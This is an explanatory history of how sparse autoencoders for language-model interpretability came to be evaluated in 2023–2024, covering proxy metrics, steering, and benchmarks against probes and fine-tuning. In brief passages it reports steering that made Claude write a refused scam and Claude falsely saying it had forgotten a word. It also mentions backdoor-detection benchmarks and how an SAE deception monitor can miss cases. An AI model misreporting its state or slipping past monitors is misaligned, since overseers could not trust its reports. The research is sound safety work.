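# Who set the new evaluation standards for sparse autoencoder research

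## How sparse autoencoders work and how they were first judged (2023 to mid-2024)

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to break down the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity as a sum of a few components from a very large set. Researchers hope that each component stands for one thing a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024, SAEs became the most popular tool in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

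Much of the interest in SAEs comes from AI safety. Someone who could read a model's internal representations might notice deception, or a request for help with a weapon, without relying on the model's own account. Whether SAEs help with this depends on how researchers test them, and the tests have changed. In 2023 and early 2024 researchers mostly asked how accurately an SAE copied a model's activity and how few pieces it needed to do so. By 2026 they expected the makers of a new SAE to try it on practical tasks, and anyone who called SAEs useful to compare them with simpler methods. Different people pushed for each of these requirements.

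### From activations to latents

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model used in early SAE work, the list has 512 entries. Most entries don't track a single concept. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

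The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once. If the hypothesis is right, one can in principle find these directions and describe each activation as a combination of the few that are active. Mathematicians had long studied this problem as dictionary learning, and an SAE is a fairly crude way to solve it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic deliberately chose SAEs because they can handle billions of training examples, and because the team worried that a stronger algorithm might find structure that the model itself cannot use.

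The SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$, which usually has many more entries than $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent (Anthropic's papers call them features), and on any given token nearly all of them should be zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

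$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to total latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The SAE is trained only on activations, with no labels for the concepts it should find. The early papers differ in details such as whether the encoder and decoder share weights. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the same matrix (transposed) for both, while Bricken and colleagues trained two separate matrices.

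### A small example of the trade-off

In a simple example, the activation is $x = (5, 2, 1)$ and the dictionary has three directions, one along each axis. Real dictionaries have far more directions, and those overlap, but the trade-off works the same way. With $\lambda = 0$, the best code is $(5, 2, 1)$. With a positive $\lambda$, the best code minimises $(p - z)^2 + \lambda z$ for each entry $p$, which gives $z = p - \lambda/2$, or zero where that would be negative.

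| Penalty λ | Code | Active latents | Squared error | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 2, 1) | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | (4, 1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 90% |
| 4 | (3, 0, 0) | 1 | 9 | 70% |

The last column compares the error with the squared length of $x$, which is 30. A shorter code is less accurate, and the arithmetic doesn't show how short the code should be. Cunningham and colleagues found the same with real models. When they varied the penalty, they got a smooth curve with no sharp bend, which they took as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition.

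The table also shows a side effect of the penalty, which researchers call shrinkage. In the second row, the penalty has removed the weakest latent, as it should, but it has also reduced each of the other two by 1. Without that reduction, the code would be $(5, 2, 0)$, which has the same two active latents but an error of 1 instead of 3. Researchers spent much of 2024 getting rid of shrinkage.

A worse problem is that an SAE can get the best possible result on both scores only by memorising an example. If the dictionary gains a fourth direction that points exactly at $(5, 2, 1)$, one latent rebuilds the activation perfectly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the limiting case in a footnote, where an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token can reconstruct everything but has no interesting structure.

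### The first yardsticks

Two of the early measures come straight from the loss. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Some papers report the fraction on the right instead, as normalised error.

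A reconstruction can be close in this sense and still miss the part of the activation that the model relies on. So researchers also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. Loss recovered puts that on a scale:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

$L_{\text{zero}}$ is the prediction loss after someone has set the activation to zero, so 0% means the SAE is no better than deleting the layer's output and 100% means the swap does no harm. Bricken and colleagues, who worked on a tiny one-layer model, recovered 79% with their main dictionary of 4,096 latents and 94.5% with one of 131,072. They advised readers to take such figures with a good deal of salt, because the last few percent may hide a long tail of rare concepts. Cunningham and colleagues gave the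 raw damage: swapping in the reconstruction at one layer of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens among which the model is still choosing.)

Neither accuracy nor sparsity says whether a person can read the latents. For that the field had autointerp, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had devised earlier in 2023 to explain single neurons. Cunningham and colleagues ran it like this:

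1. They took 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each and recorded how strongly the latent fired on every token.
2. They showed GPT-4 five of the twenty fragments with the strongest firing and asked it to explain what the latent responds to.
3. They gave GPT-3.5 the explanation and asked it to predict the firing, token by token, on five more strong fragments and five random ones.
4. The correlation between predicted and actual firing became the latent's score.

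The researchers skipped any latent that fired on fewer than twenty fragments. The scores were modest in absolute terms. Among the first five latents in one layer, they ranged from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a latent that responded to the number 5 and weakly to some names. Scores fell considerably when the researchers tested only on random fragments.

Their average latent still beat the model's own neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The lead was large in the early layers, but ICA matched the SAE by layer 4, and in the last layer the SAE was hardly better than any of the alternatives.

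The 2023 papers already included baselines, but they compared ways of decomposing activations and favoured those that produced the most interpretable pieces. The nearest thing to a task was an experiment on sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the model has to supply the right name. Cunningham and colleagues replaced latent values with those from a sentence about someone else, and counted how many replacements they needed before the model's predictions changed to match. They needed fewer with SAE latents than with PCA components. The experiment measured how precisely an SAE locates a behaviour, but it did not test whether anyone could do useful work with one.

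Bricken and colleagues also used autointerp, with Claude as the reader, but they trusted human judgement more. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which, across 412 samples that covered both weak and strong firing. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. There was only one rater and the sample was small, but those limits are unlikely to account for such a large gap. The team also retrained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, an early version of the random controls that others later used to criticize SAEs.

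### Who was involved

The two 2023 papers appeared within weeks of each other, and only one came from a large laboratory. Cunningham and his co-authors listed affiliations with EleutherAI (an open research collective), Apollo Research, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and MATS, a training programme that pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors, many of them at laboratories. Their work grew out of an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge on the Alignment Forum, a public site where researchers post and discuss technical alignment work without waiting for peer review. Bricken and colleagues cited both the interim report and the Cunningham paper.

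Independent researchers therefore contributed as much to the first evaluation standards as Anthropic did. The groups also overlapped. Hoagy Cunningham, who had been one of the independent researchers, was by May 2024 a co-author of Anthropic's next major SAE paper.

### Why proxies were attractive

None of the scores above measures whether an SAE has found the right latents, because nobody has a list of the right ones to compare against, as researchers do with labels for an image classifier. The latents also change with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a scheme for writing data as plain characters, in a dictionary of 512 latents, and three in a dictionary of 4,096. One of the three puzzled the team until they noticed that it fired on base64 that encoded readable text. They had no reference list to show whether the single latent or the three were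 correct. They conjectured that some ideal set of "true features" exists, which larger dictionaries approach by splitting coarse latents into finer ones, but they stayed agnostic on whether models really consist of features.

The researchers had tried hard to find a single metric for whether an SAE was working. They first tried the total information in the autoencoder and the data, because they thought the shortest description would be the best, but this did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. They ended up relying on inspection, how often latents fired, reconstruction error, and toy models whose correct answers they had built in. They openly asked for better metrics.

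In spring 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported difficulties using toy models to study SAEs. The team had several problems when it tried SAEs on small transformers compiled from known programs. A simpler toy model was too simple for the team to learn anything from it about language models. These findings appeared in a progress update on the Alignment Forum, which the team asked readers to treat like ideas from a colleague at a lab meeting.

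That left the proxies: L0, reconstruction error and loss recovered. Teams could compute these with little computing power and no human raters, and could treat SAE training as an ordinary engineering problem of optimizing a number. At Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the training loss this way in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They called it "a useful proxy" because dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable latents, and they used it to plot how results improve with computing power and to choose the settings for their largest run.

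Under the heading "Inability to Evaluate", the same authors wrote that they did not know how to trade error against sparsity, or how they would recognise a good trade if they made one. When they tried a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, the proxy metrics improved but the latents became less interpretable, for reasons they could not identify. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is separate from recovering a specified structure. Later benchmarks found that gains on proxies often fail to carry over to tasks, but in 2024 few researchers had checked.

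### Golden Gate Claude

Until *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out on 21 May 2024, the obvious doubt about SAEs was that they might only work on toy models. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

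Those figures alone would have interested specialists. The thing people remembered was the steering. To steer a model is to change its output by editing its activations while it runs. With an SAE, one picks a latent $i$, forces it to a chosen value $\alpha$, and leaves everything else in the activation alone, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct:

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_i)\, d_i$$

When the researchers forced the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Forcing a latent for scam emails just as far above its maximum made the model write a scam it would ordinarily refuse to write. Two days after the paper came out, Anthropic put Golden Gate Claude online for the public, a version with the bridge latent turned up that mentioned the bridge in answers about almost anything.

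The demonstration is good evidence that the latent plays a causal part in what the model writes. The team had guessed the latent's meaning from the texts on which it fired, and the guess correctly predicted what would happen when they forced the latent on elsewhere. The demonstration is much weaker evidence that an SAE is a good way to control a model. Anyone can get a chatbot to talk about a bridge by asking it to, and without a comparison to prompting, the demonstration cannot show that the SAE added anything. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they aimed to establish causal effects, and acknowledged that they had not rigorously compared their latents with other steering methods.

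They did make one small comparison with linear probes, which would later become the strongest competitor to SAEs. A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's raw activations $x$. Given labelled examples with and without some property, training finds weights $w$ and a threshold such that $w \cdot x$ is above the threshold when the property is present. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) regard an SAE as a large set of unlabelled linear probes, which helps explain why the two methods compete. If you already know what you want to detect and have labelled examples, you can train the probe you need.

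For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues built probe directions by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones, using the same handful of examples that had led them to the matching latents. They could not interpret any of these directions, and in most cases could not steer with them. This was a weak baseline because probes normally learn from far more data, and they limited their conclusion to cases with very few examples. They said it remained to be seen whether doing better in such cases was "a compelling advantage in practice".

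Their two arguments for SAEs did not really depend on the comparison. First, training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once and yields millions of directions, whereas a probe needs its own dataset for every concept. Second, an SAE can reveal something no one thought to look for. When Claude was told to forget a word and replied that it had, the team noticed an active latent for internal conflict. Increasing that latent's activation made the model reply that it still knew the word. Defenders of SAEs have used both arguments ever since, and neither is easy to test with a score.

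### Better curves, and a complaint about curves

Meanwhile the laboratories competed on the proxies. The standard picture in an SAE paper had L0 on one axis and reconstruction error on the other, and a new design earned its place by giving a lower curve. The target was shrinkage. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind produced two remedies in 2024. Their Gated SAE separates the decision about which latents are active from the estimate of how active they are, so that the sparsity penalty no longer drags down the survivors. Their JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$ and lets anything above it through at full strength:

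$$z_i = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } v_i \ge \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $v_i$ is the encoder's output before the cut. With a threshold of 1.5, the activation in the earlier example becomes $(5, 2, 0)$, with no shaving. Training can then penalise L0 itself instead of the L1 stand-in.

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI responded with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 in advance, so no sparsity penalty is needed. On the usual curve, TopK clearly beat the plain ReLU design and was about level with Gated. They also trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% of them were dead.

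The same paper contains the most direct criticism of the proxies from this period. Gao and colleagues wrote that the end goal was "to find features useful for applications", not to improve the sparsity curve. They also showed that loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is. The metric uses a baseline in which a whole layer's activations are set to zero, which damages a large model so badly that almost any replacement scores well by comparison. Their GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2%. They preferred to measure how much training compute would produce a model as good as GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in. For the same SAE, this was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

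Gao and colleagues also criticized autointerp. A neuron in the earlier OpenAI work fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and an explanation that covered every instance of "stop" scored highly although it was far too broad. Explanations scored well if they covered the cases where the neuron fired, and lost little for covering many others. Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as larger dictionaries produced more specific latents. Google DeepMind's team had already expressed a milder concern, that autointerp adds some information to the easily computed metrics but may introduce systematic biases.

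In place of the old scores Gao and colleagues proposed four:

- how much the language model's predictions suffer when the reconstruction replaces the activation;
- whether the SAE contains latents for properties one would expect, such as sentiment or the language of a text;
- whether simple explanations match a latent's firing in both directions, covering it without covering too much;
- whether removing one latent changes the model's output in only a few places.

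The second metric in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" anticipated later evaluations. For each of 61 classification datasets, a one-input classifier was trained on every latent, and the best result was recorded. This comes close to a downstream task, meaning one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability. The latents beat individual entries of the raw activation, but that was a weak baseline. The comparison left out a probe on the whole activation, which is what a practitioner would use. The paper called the metric noisy and said that it assumes a lot about which concepts are natural for a model to have.

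The four measures also gave conflicting results. With more active latents per token, the classification scores and the effects of removal improved up to a point, while the simple explanations got worse. This meant an SAE could be best for a particular purpose but not in general. Gao and colleagues left the study of purposes to future work, listing steering and anomaly detection among the candidates.

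### Gemma Scope

For most of this period, only the people who trained a large SAE evaluated it. Cunningham and colleagues could train an SAE in under an hour on one graphics card, but the language model they studied had only 70 million parameters. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders could not repeat Anthropic's experiments on it. OpenAI released its code and SAEs for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, but only a viewer for the GPT-4 SAE.

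Google DeepMind changed this in the summer of 2024 by releasing Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models that anyone could download. Tom Lieberum and colleagues, who built it, reported that the project used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, and produced hundreds of billions of SAE parameters.

That much computation would cost roughly $210,000 to $350,000 to rent. Training GPT-3 took about $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and a fifth of this is about $6.3 \times 10^{22}$. An accelerator that manages $10^{14}$ useful operations a second would need about 175,000 hours, at $1.20 to $2.00 an hour. The estimate excludes the cost of storage and of running Gemma to collect the activations. Few university groups could spend that much on a tool whose value was still in question.

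Using the finished SAEs takes little compute by comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen, two researchers at the Technical University of Denmark, developed their steering experiments on Gemma Scope with an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and could run most of the full set within a day on one server. The public website Neuronpedia already had descriptions of many of the latents, which they used as a baseline for their own labelling method. From mid-2024, a doctoral student or a MATS participant could test whether a serious SAE for a fairly capable model was useful. Because everyone could download the same SAEs, groups that disagreed could at least argue about the same ones. However, several later verdicts on SAEs in general rely heavily on this one collection, which came from one lab and used one architecture.

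## First tests on practical tasks (2024)

Some researchers tried SAEs on practical problems before Gemma Scope existed. The first serious attempt appeared in March 2024, two months before Golden Gate Claude, and used SAEs that an academic group had trained itself. By the end of the year, other groups had run tests on GPT-2 small, the smaller Gemma models and networks trained on board games. Some tested only whether an SAE could do a task or recover a known answer, while others also tested whether it outperformed existing methods. Both standards were public well before March 2025, when Google DeepMind announced that it was deprioritizing SAE research.

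### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAEs to repair a classifier that was meant to identify professions but had mostly learned gender. Three of the six authors worked at Northeastern University, and the others were at MIT, at the Technion in Israel, or independent. They built a training set from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies, in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could succeed by learning either profession or gender. The classifier, which read the activations of Pythia-70M, was then tested on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. It named the right profession 62% of the time. Scored on gender instead, its predictions were 87% accurate.

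Their repair method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent matters to the classifier. If $m$ is the classifier's loss on a biography, then switching off latent $i$ changes the loss by roughly $-z_i \, \partial m / \partial z_i$. (The team made this more accurate by averaging the gradient over ten points between zero and $z_i$.)
2. Look at the texts on which each influential latent fires, and judge whether it has anything to do with the task.
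3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still off.

The first step picked out 67 latents. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased set | 61.9% | 24.4% |
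| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons switched off | 75.5% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier handles least well. Concept bottleneck probing is a rival method in which the classifier receives only the similarity between a text's representation and each concept on a list. For the neuron row, Marks and colleagues could not interpret individual neurons, so they used the balanced data to find the 55 that contributed most to detecting gender. This gave the neuron method an unfair advantage, but SHIFT still did much better.

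The setting was also well chosen, because few other methods work in it. Most ways of removing a bias need labelled examples that separate the bias from the real signal, such as male nurses, and Marks and colleagues assumed that nobody had any. Other researchers soon adopted the setting, and in November *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used it to examine SAEs specialised for rare concepts.

No one published the most obvious simple alternative until a year later, in March 2025, when Tim Hua, in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, deleted the pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary linear probe on the rest. It scored 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. That probe used activations from layer 1 of the model. At layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had worked, word deletion reached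 only 86.5%. Someone with only biased data would have had no obvious way to know that layer 1 was better, so the comparison slightly favors word deletion. But Hua also found that most of the effect came from ten of the 55 latents, those based on the model's activations before it has processed any context. Switching off those ten alone gave 85.6%, so the SAE seems to have succeeded largely by finding gendered words.

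Hua blamed the dataset for being too easy and did not conclude that SHIFT was a bad method. In a comment, Marks agreed with the main criticism. He distinguished between testing whether a method works as intended, which SHIFT did, and testing whether it outperforms the alternatives, which he thought people often underrate. He worried that SHIFT might have worked only because it amounted to deleting words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion failed. He still saw an advantage in SHIFT because it can expose a correlation that nobody has noticed, whereas deleting gendered words requires already knowing that gender is the problem.

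### Calls for competitive results

Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, made the clearest early statement of both demands. In 2023 he had written a series of posts, the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, arguing that engineers working on alignment made little use of interpretability tools. That May he discussed the series on the podcast AXRP (2023), along with a paper that benchmarked interpretability tools on whether they could find backdoors planted in neural networks. He was therefore used to judging such tools by whether they worked on practical tasks.

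On 5 May 2024 Casper published a list of ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do, with a probability for each. *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out on 21 May, and he scored it against the list the same day in *EIS XIII*. By his count it did the first three and none of the rest. He credited the paper with a proof of concept for a useful kind of task, but not with finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as other methods could. He wrote that interpretability would need to be "useful and competitive in practical applications" if it was ever to help with safety. Anthropic had instead shown selected examples. He also suspected that the work might be better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety research.

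Casper also scored the paper on all ten items. It earned $1-p$ for each one it did and lost $p$ for each one it did not, where $p was the probability he had given that item. His result of −0.74 means that he had expected about 3.7 successes and saw 3. That shortfall is small given his strong language, and his argument depends much more on which items were missing, such as the comparison with existing methods.

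One reader asked whether the steering experiments counted as practical. Casper replied that the researchers should have chosen a set of edits in advance and then tried to make them with SAEs, instead of showing edits that happened to work. He also wanted comparisons with fine-tuning, other steering methods and careful selection of training data. He conceded that the up-front cost of an SAE would make a fair comparison hard, but thought one was still needed. Another reader defended Anthropic, arguing that outsiders could run the missing experiments, while only a laboratory could find out whether SAEs worked on a large model.

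The moderators of LessWrong, a forum closely tied to the Alignment Forum, selected the post for wider promotion. Someone opened a prediction market on Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, on whether anyone would achieve at least eight of the ten accomplishments within a year on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025.

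Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, made a similar complaint from outside the AI safety community. On 5 August 2024 he wrote on Twitter that the rapid convergence on SAEs seemed premature, because there was "no record of empirical successes" to justify focusing on them and excluding other options. By this standard, SAEs had to be useful enough to justify a whole field neglecting the alternatives. Potts did not mention SHIFT, which was already five months old, though one success on a 70-million-parameter model was little evidence. Neither critic changed what the laboratories did that year.

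### Tests with a known answer

Other researchers set a less demanding standard. They tested whether an SAE had found the right latents, using settings where they could specify the right answers beforehand. They compared SAEs with other methods mainly to see what score was possible.

In May 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task with GPT-2 small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. The project came out of MATS, and Nanda led interpretability research at Google DeepMind. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out in detail how GPT-2 small does this. It relies on which name is repeated, what the other name is, and which of the two came first.

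From labelled sentences they built a dictionary by hand. The direction for a fact with value $v$ is the average activation over all sentences with that value, minus the overall average:

$$u_v = \mathbb{E}[x \mid v] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

To make the model act as though the sentence had mentioned Alice instead of Mary, the team subtracted Mary's direction and added Alice's. More than 80% of the time, these edits had the same effect as swapping in activations from a real sentence about Alice. In a post about the project, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, the team called such a dictionary of directions a "skyline", meaning a level that a good SAE might reach.

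The SAEs fell well short of it. For each edit, a search procedure picked the latents whose removal or addition would bring the activation closest to the target. In SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind, editing up to six latents could change the order of the names, but had limited success changing the names themselves. SAEs trained on ordinary web text, as most published ones are, often needed 32 or more edits to have a clear effect. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs on the task sentences with the dictionary directions frozen at their random starting values, and these did about as well as the web-text SAEs.

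They also found that an SAE can miss a concept the model relies on when another concept is slightly stronger. At one point in the network the model uses both names, but the SAEs learned latents only for the one whose directions were slightly longer. When the team weakened the representation of that name, latents for the other began to appear.

However, the web-text SAEs were mediocre even by the old measures, and the team had not tuned them thoroughly. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* reported a different result in its later version, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. The abstract of that version describes the newer Gated and TopK designs as competitive with the supervised dictionary. The test is hard to repeat on other language model behaviours, because few are understood as well as this one.

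Board games provided more known answers to test against. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs for each of two small transformers, one that predicts chess moves and one that predicts Othello moves. Adam Karvonen and two co-authors were independent, and the other six worked at universities, including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. The models were never shown a board, but a linear probe can recover which piece is on which square from their activations, so a good SAE should have latents for facts such as "there is a knight on f3".

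The team proposed two scores. Both rest on F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the latent is right when it fires) and recall (how many of the true cases it catches). Coverage takes the best single latent $i$ and firing threshold $t$ for each fact $g$ in a set $G$, and averages their F1:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(i, t; g)$$

Board reconstruction evaluates latents together. For each fact about the board, it selects every latent that is at least 95% precise for that fact and treats the fact as true whenever any of those latents fires. It then compares the resulting board with the real one.

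Coverage and reconstruction can differ a lot. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions, and four latents each activate on a different 25 of them and on no other positions. Each latent has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, so its F1 score, and therefore the coverage for this fact, is 0.4. Together the four latents identify all 100 positions, so reconstruction is perfect.

| Game and score | SAE on an untrained model | Best SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
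|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The low scores on an untrained model show that the SAEs captured something the trained model had learned. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that they captured most of the information about the board but spread it over many narrow latents. Karvonen and colleagues also found a real difference that the proxies did not show. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones scored higher on the new metrics.

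Linear probes beat every SAE in the table. Karvonen and colleagues treated the probes' scores as an upper limit and concluded that SAEs do not capture everything the model knows. They acknowledged that their scores did not address how anyone could use the latents for a downstream task. By October 2024, *SAGE*, a rival proposal for evaluating large SAEs, had criticized tests on toy models because the results may not carry over to real language models. It also criticized tests like that of Makelov and colleagues because they require so much prior knowledge of the circuit.

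David Chanin and colleagues, working at LASR Labs, a London training programme for AI safety researchers, used spelling as an even simpler source of known answers. Their paper *A is for Absorption* (September 2024) checked whether an SAE has a latent that fires on all words starting with a given letter, such as S. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, such latents often failed to fire on some words for no obvious reason. A latent might fire on nearly every S-word but not on "short", because a separate latent for "short" represented its first letter instead. The researchers called this feature absorption.

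Absorption happens because it lowers the training loss. Suppose an activation contains two directions at strength 1, one for "starts with S" and one for "short", and that both have length 1 and are at right angles. With one latent for each direction, the reconstruction is perfect, L0 is 2, and the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation equally well alone. L0 then falls to 1 and the penalty to about $1.4\lambda$, but the "starts with S" latent no longer fires on an activation that contains its direction.

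To measure the problem, the team first trained classifiers on only $k$ latents at a time. If accuracy jumped when $k$ went from 1 to 2, the SAE had split the letter between two latents, as it had with L but not with N. They then calculated an absorption rate, which is roughly how often none of a letter's latents fire while some other latent carries the information. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates. This matters beyond spelling because a latent used to monitor a model for deception needs to fire on every kind of deception, and looking only at the texts where it fires will not reveal the cases it misses.

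### Tests against existing methods

Jing Huang, Potts, Atticus Geiger and others published *RAVEL* in February 2024. This benchmark tests whether an interpretability method can find where a model keeps one fact about something and change it without disturbing related facts. They compared five families of methods on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2. A version of distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that Geiger and Potts had helped develop, did best. DAS rotates the model's activations into new coordinates and learns, from examples of how the output should change, which coordinates hold which fact.

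In September, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) applied the test to four publicly available SAEs in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. Both authors belonged to the Pr(Ai)²R Group, a research group outside the laboratories. They complained that researchers had invested more in scaling SAEs than in evaluating them. Their task used 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew. Copying the "country" latents from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan, but still in Europe. For each method, a trained mask determined which units to copy. The final score averaged the accuracy on the fact that should change and the fact that should stay the same.

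| Units copied to change the country | Score at layer 1 | Score at layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Joseph Bloom's SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo Research's SAE, first version | 54 | 44 |
| Apollo Research's SAE, second version | 59 | 44 |

DAS learned this task from labelled examples, so Chaudhary and Geiger used it as a ceiling and raw neurons as the baseline. Only OpenAI's SAE did about as well as the neurons. At layer 1, the neuron mask copied 89% of all neurons. The country was right 96% of the time and the continent only 46%, for an average score of 71, which is about what one would expect from replacing nearly the whole activation. Reaching 71 therefore requires hardly any separation of the two facts, and three of the four SAEs scored lower.

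Some of the SAEs failed before anyone edited a latent. Passing the activation through the second Apollo SAE at layer 1 was enough to remove the model's knowledge of the cities. The old measures were still of some use here, since the TopK SAE had the lowest reconstruction error of the four and also did best on the task. But the study covered only one small model and two facts, and it used only cities with one-token names.

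The next test was on a problem that safety researchers face, how to make a model forget dangerous biology. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), MATS participants Eoin Farrell and Yeu-Tong Lau worked with Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. They used the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that the model got right in all 24 possible orders of the answers, which left 172 of 1,273 for Gemma 2B.

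They looked for latents that fired often on hazardous text and rarely on Wikipedia. Wherever such a latent fired, they forced it to a negative value, which is the steering edit with $\alpha$ below zero. Setting the latent to zero did nothing. On one question, about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model still gave the right answer with over 99% confidence. When they set the latent to about −20, the model switched to a wrong answer with equal confidence. The edit worked for 19 of the 24 orderings of that question's answer choices.

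The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces scrambled activations but ordinary text does not. On Gemma 2 2B, with a Gemma Scope SAE, Farrell and colleagues could remove about as much knowledge as RMU did. The SAE edits damaged answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, though they seemed to disturb predictions on web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before SAE unlearning became comparable to fine-tuning.

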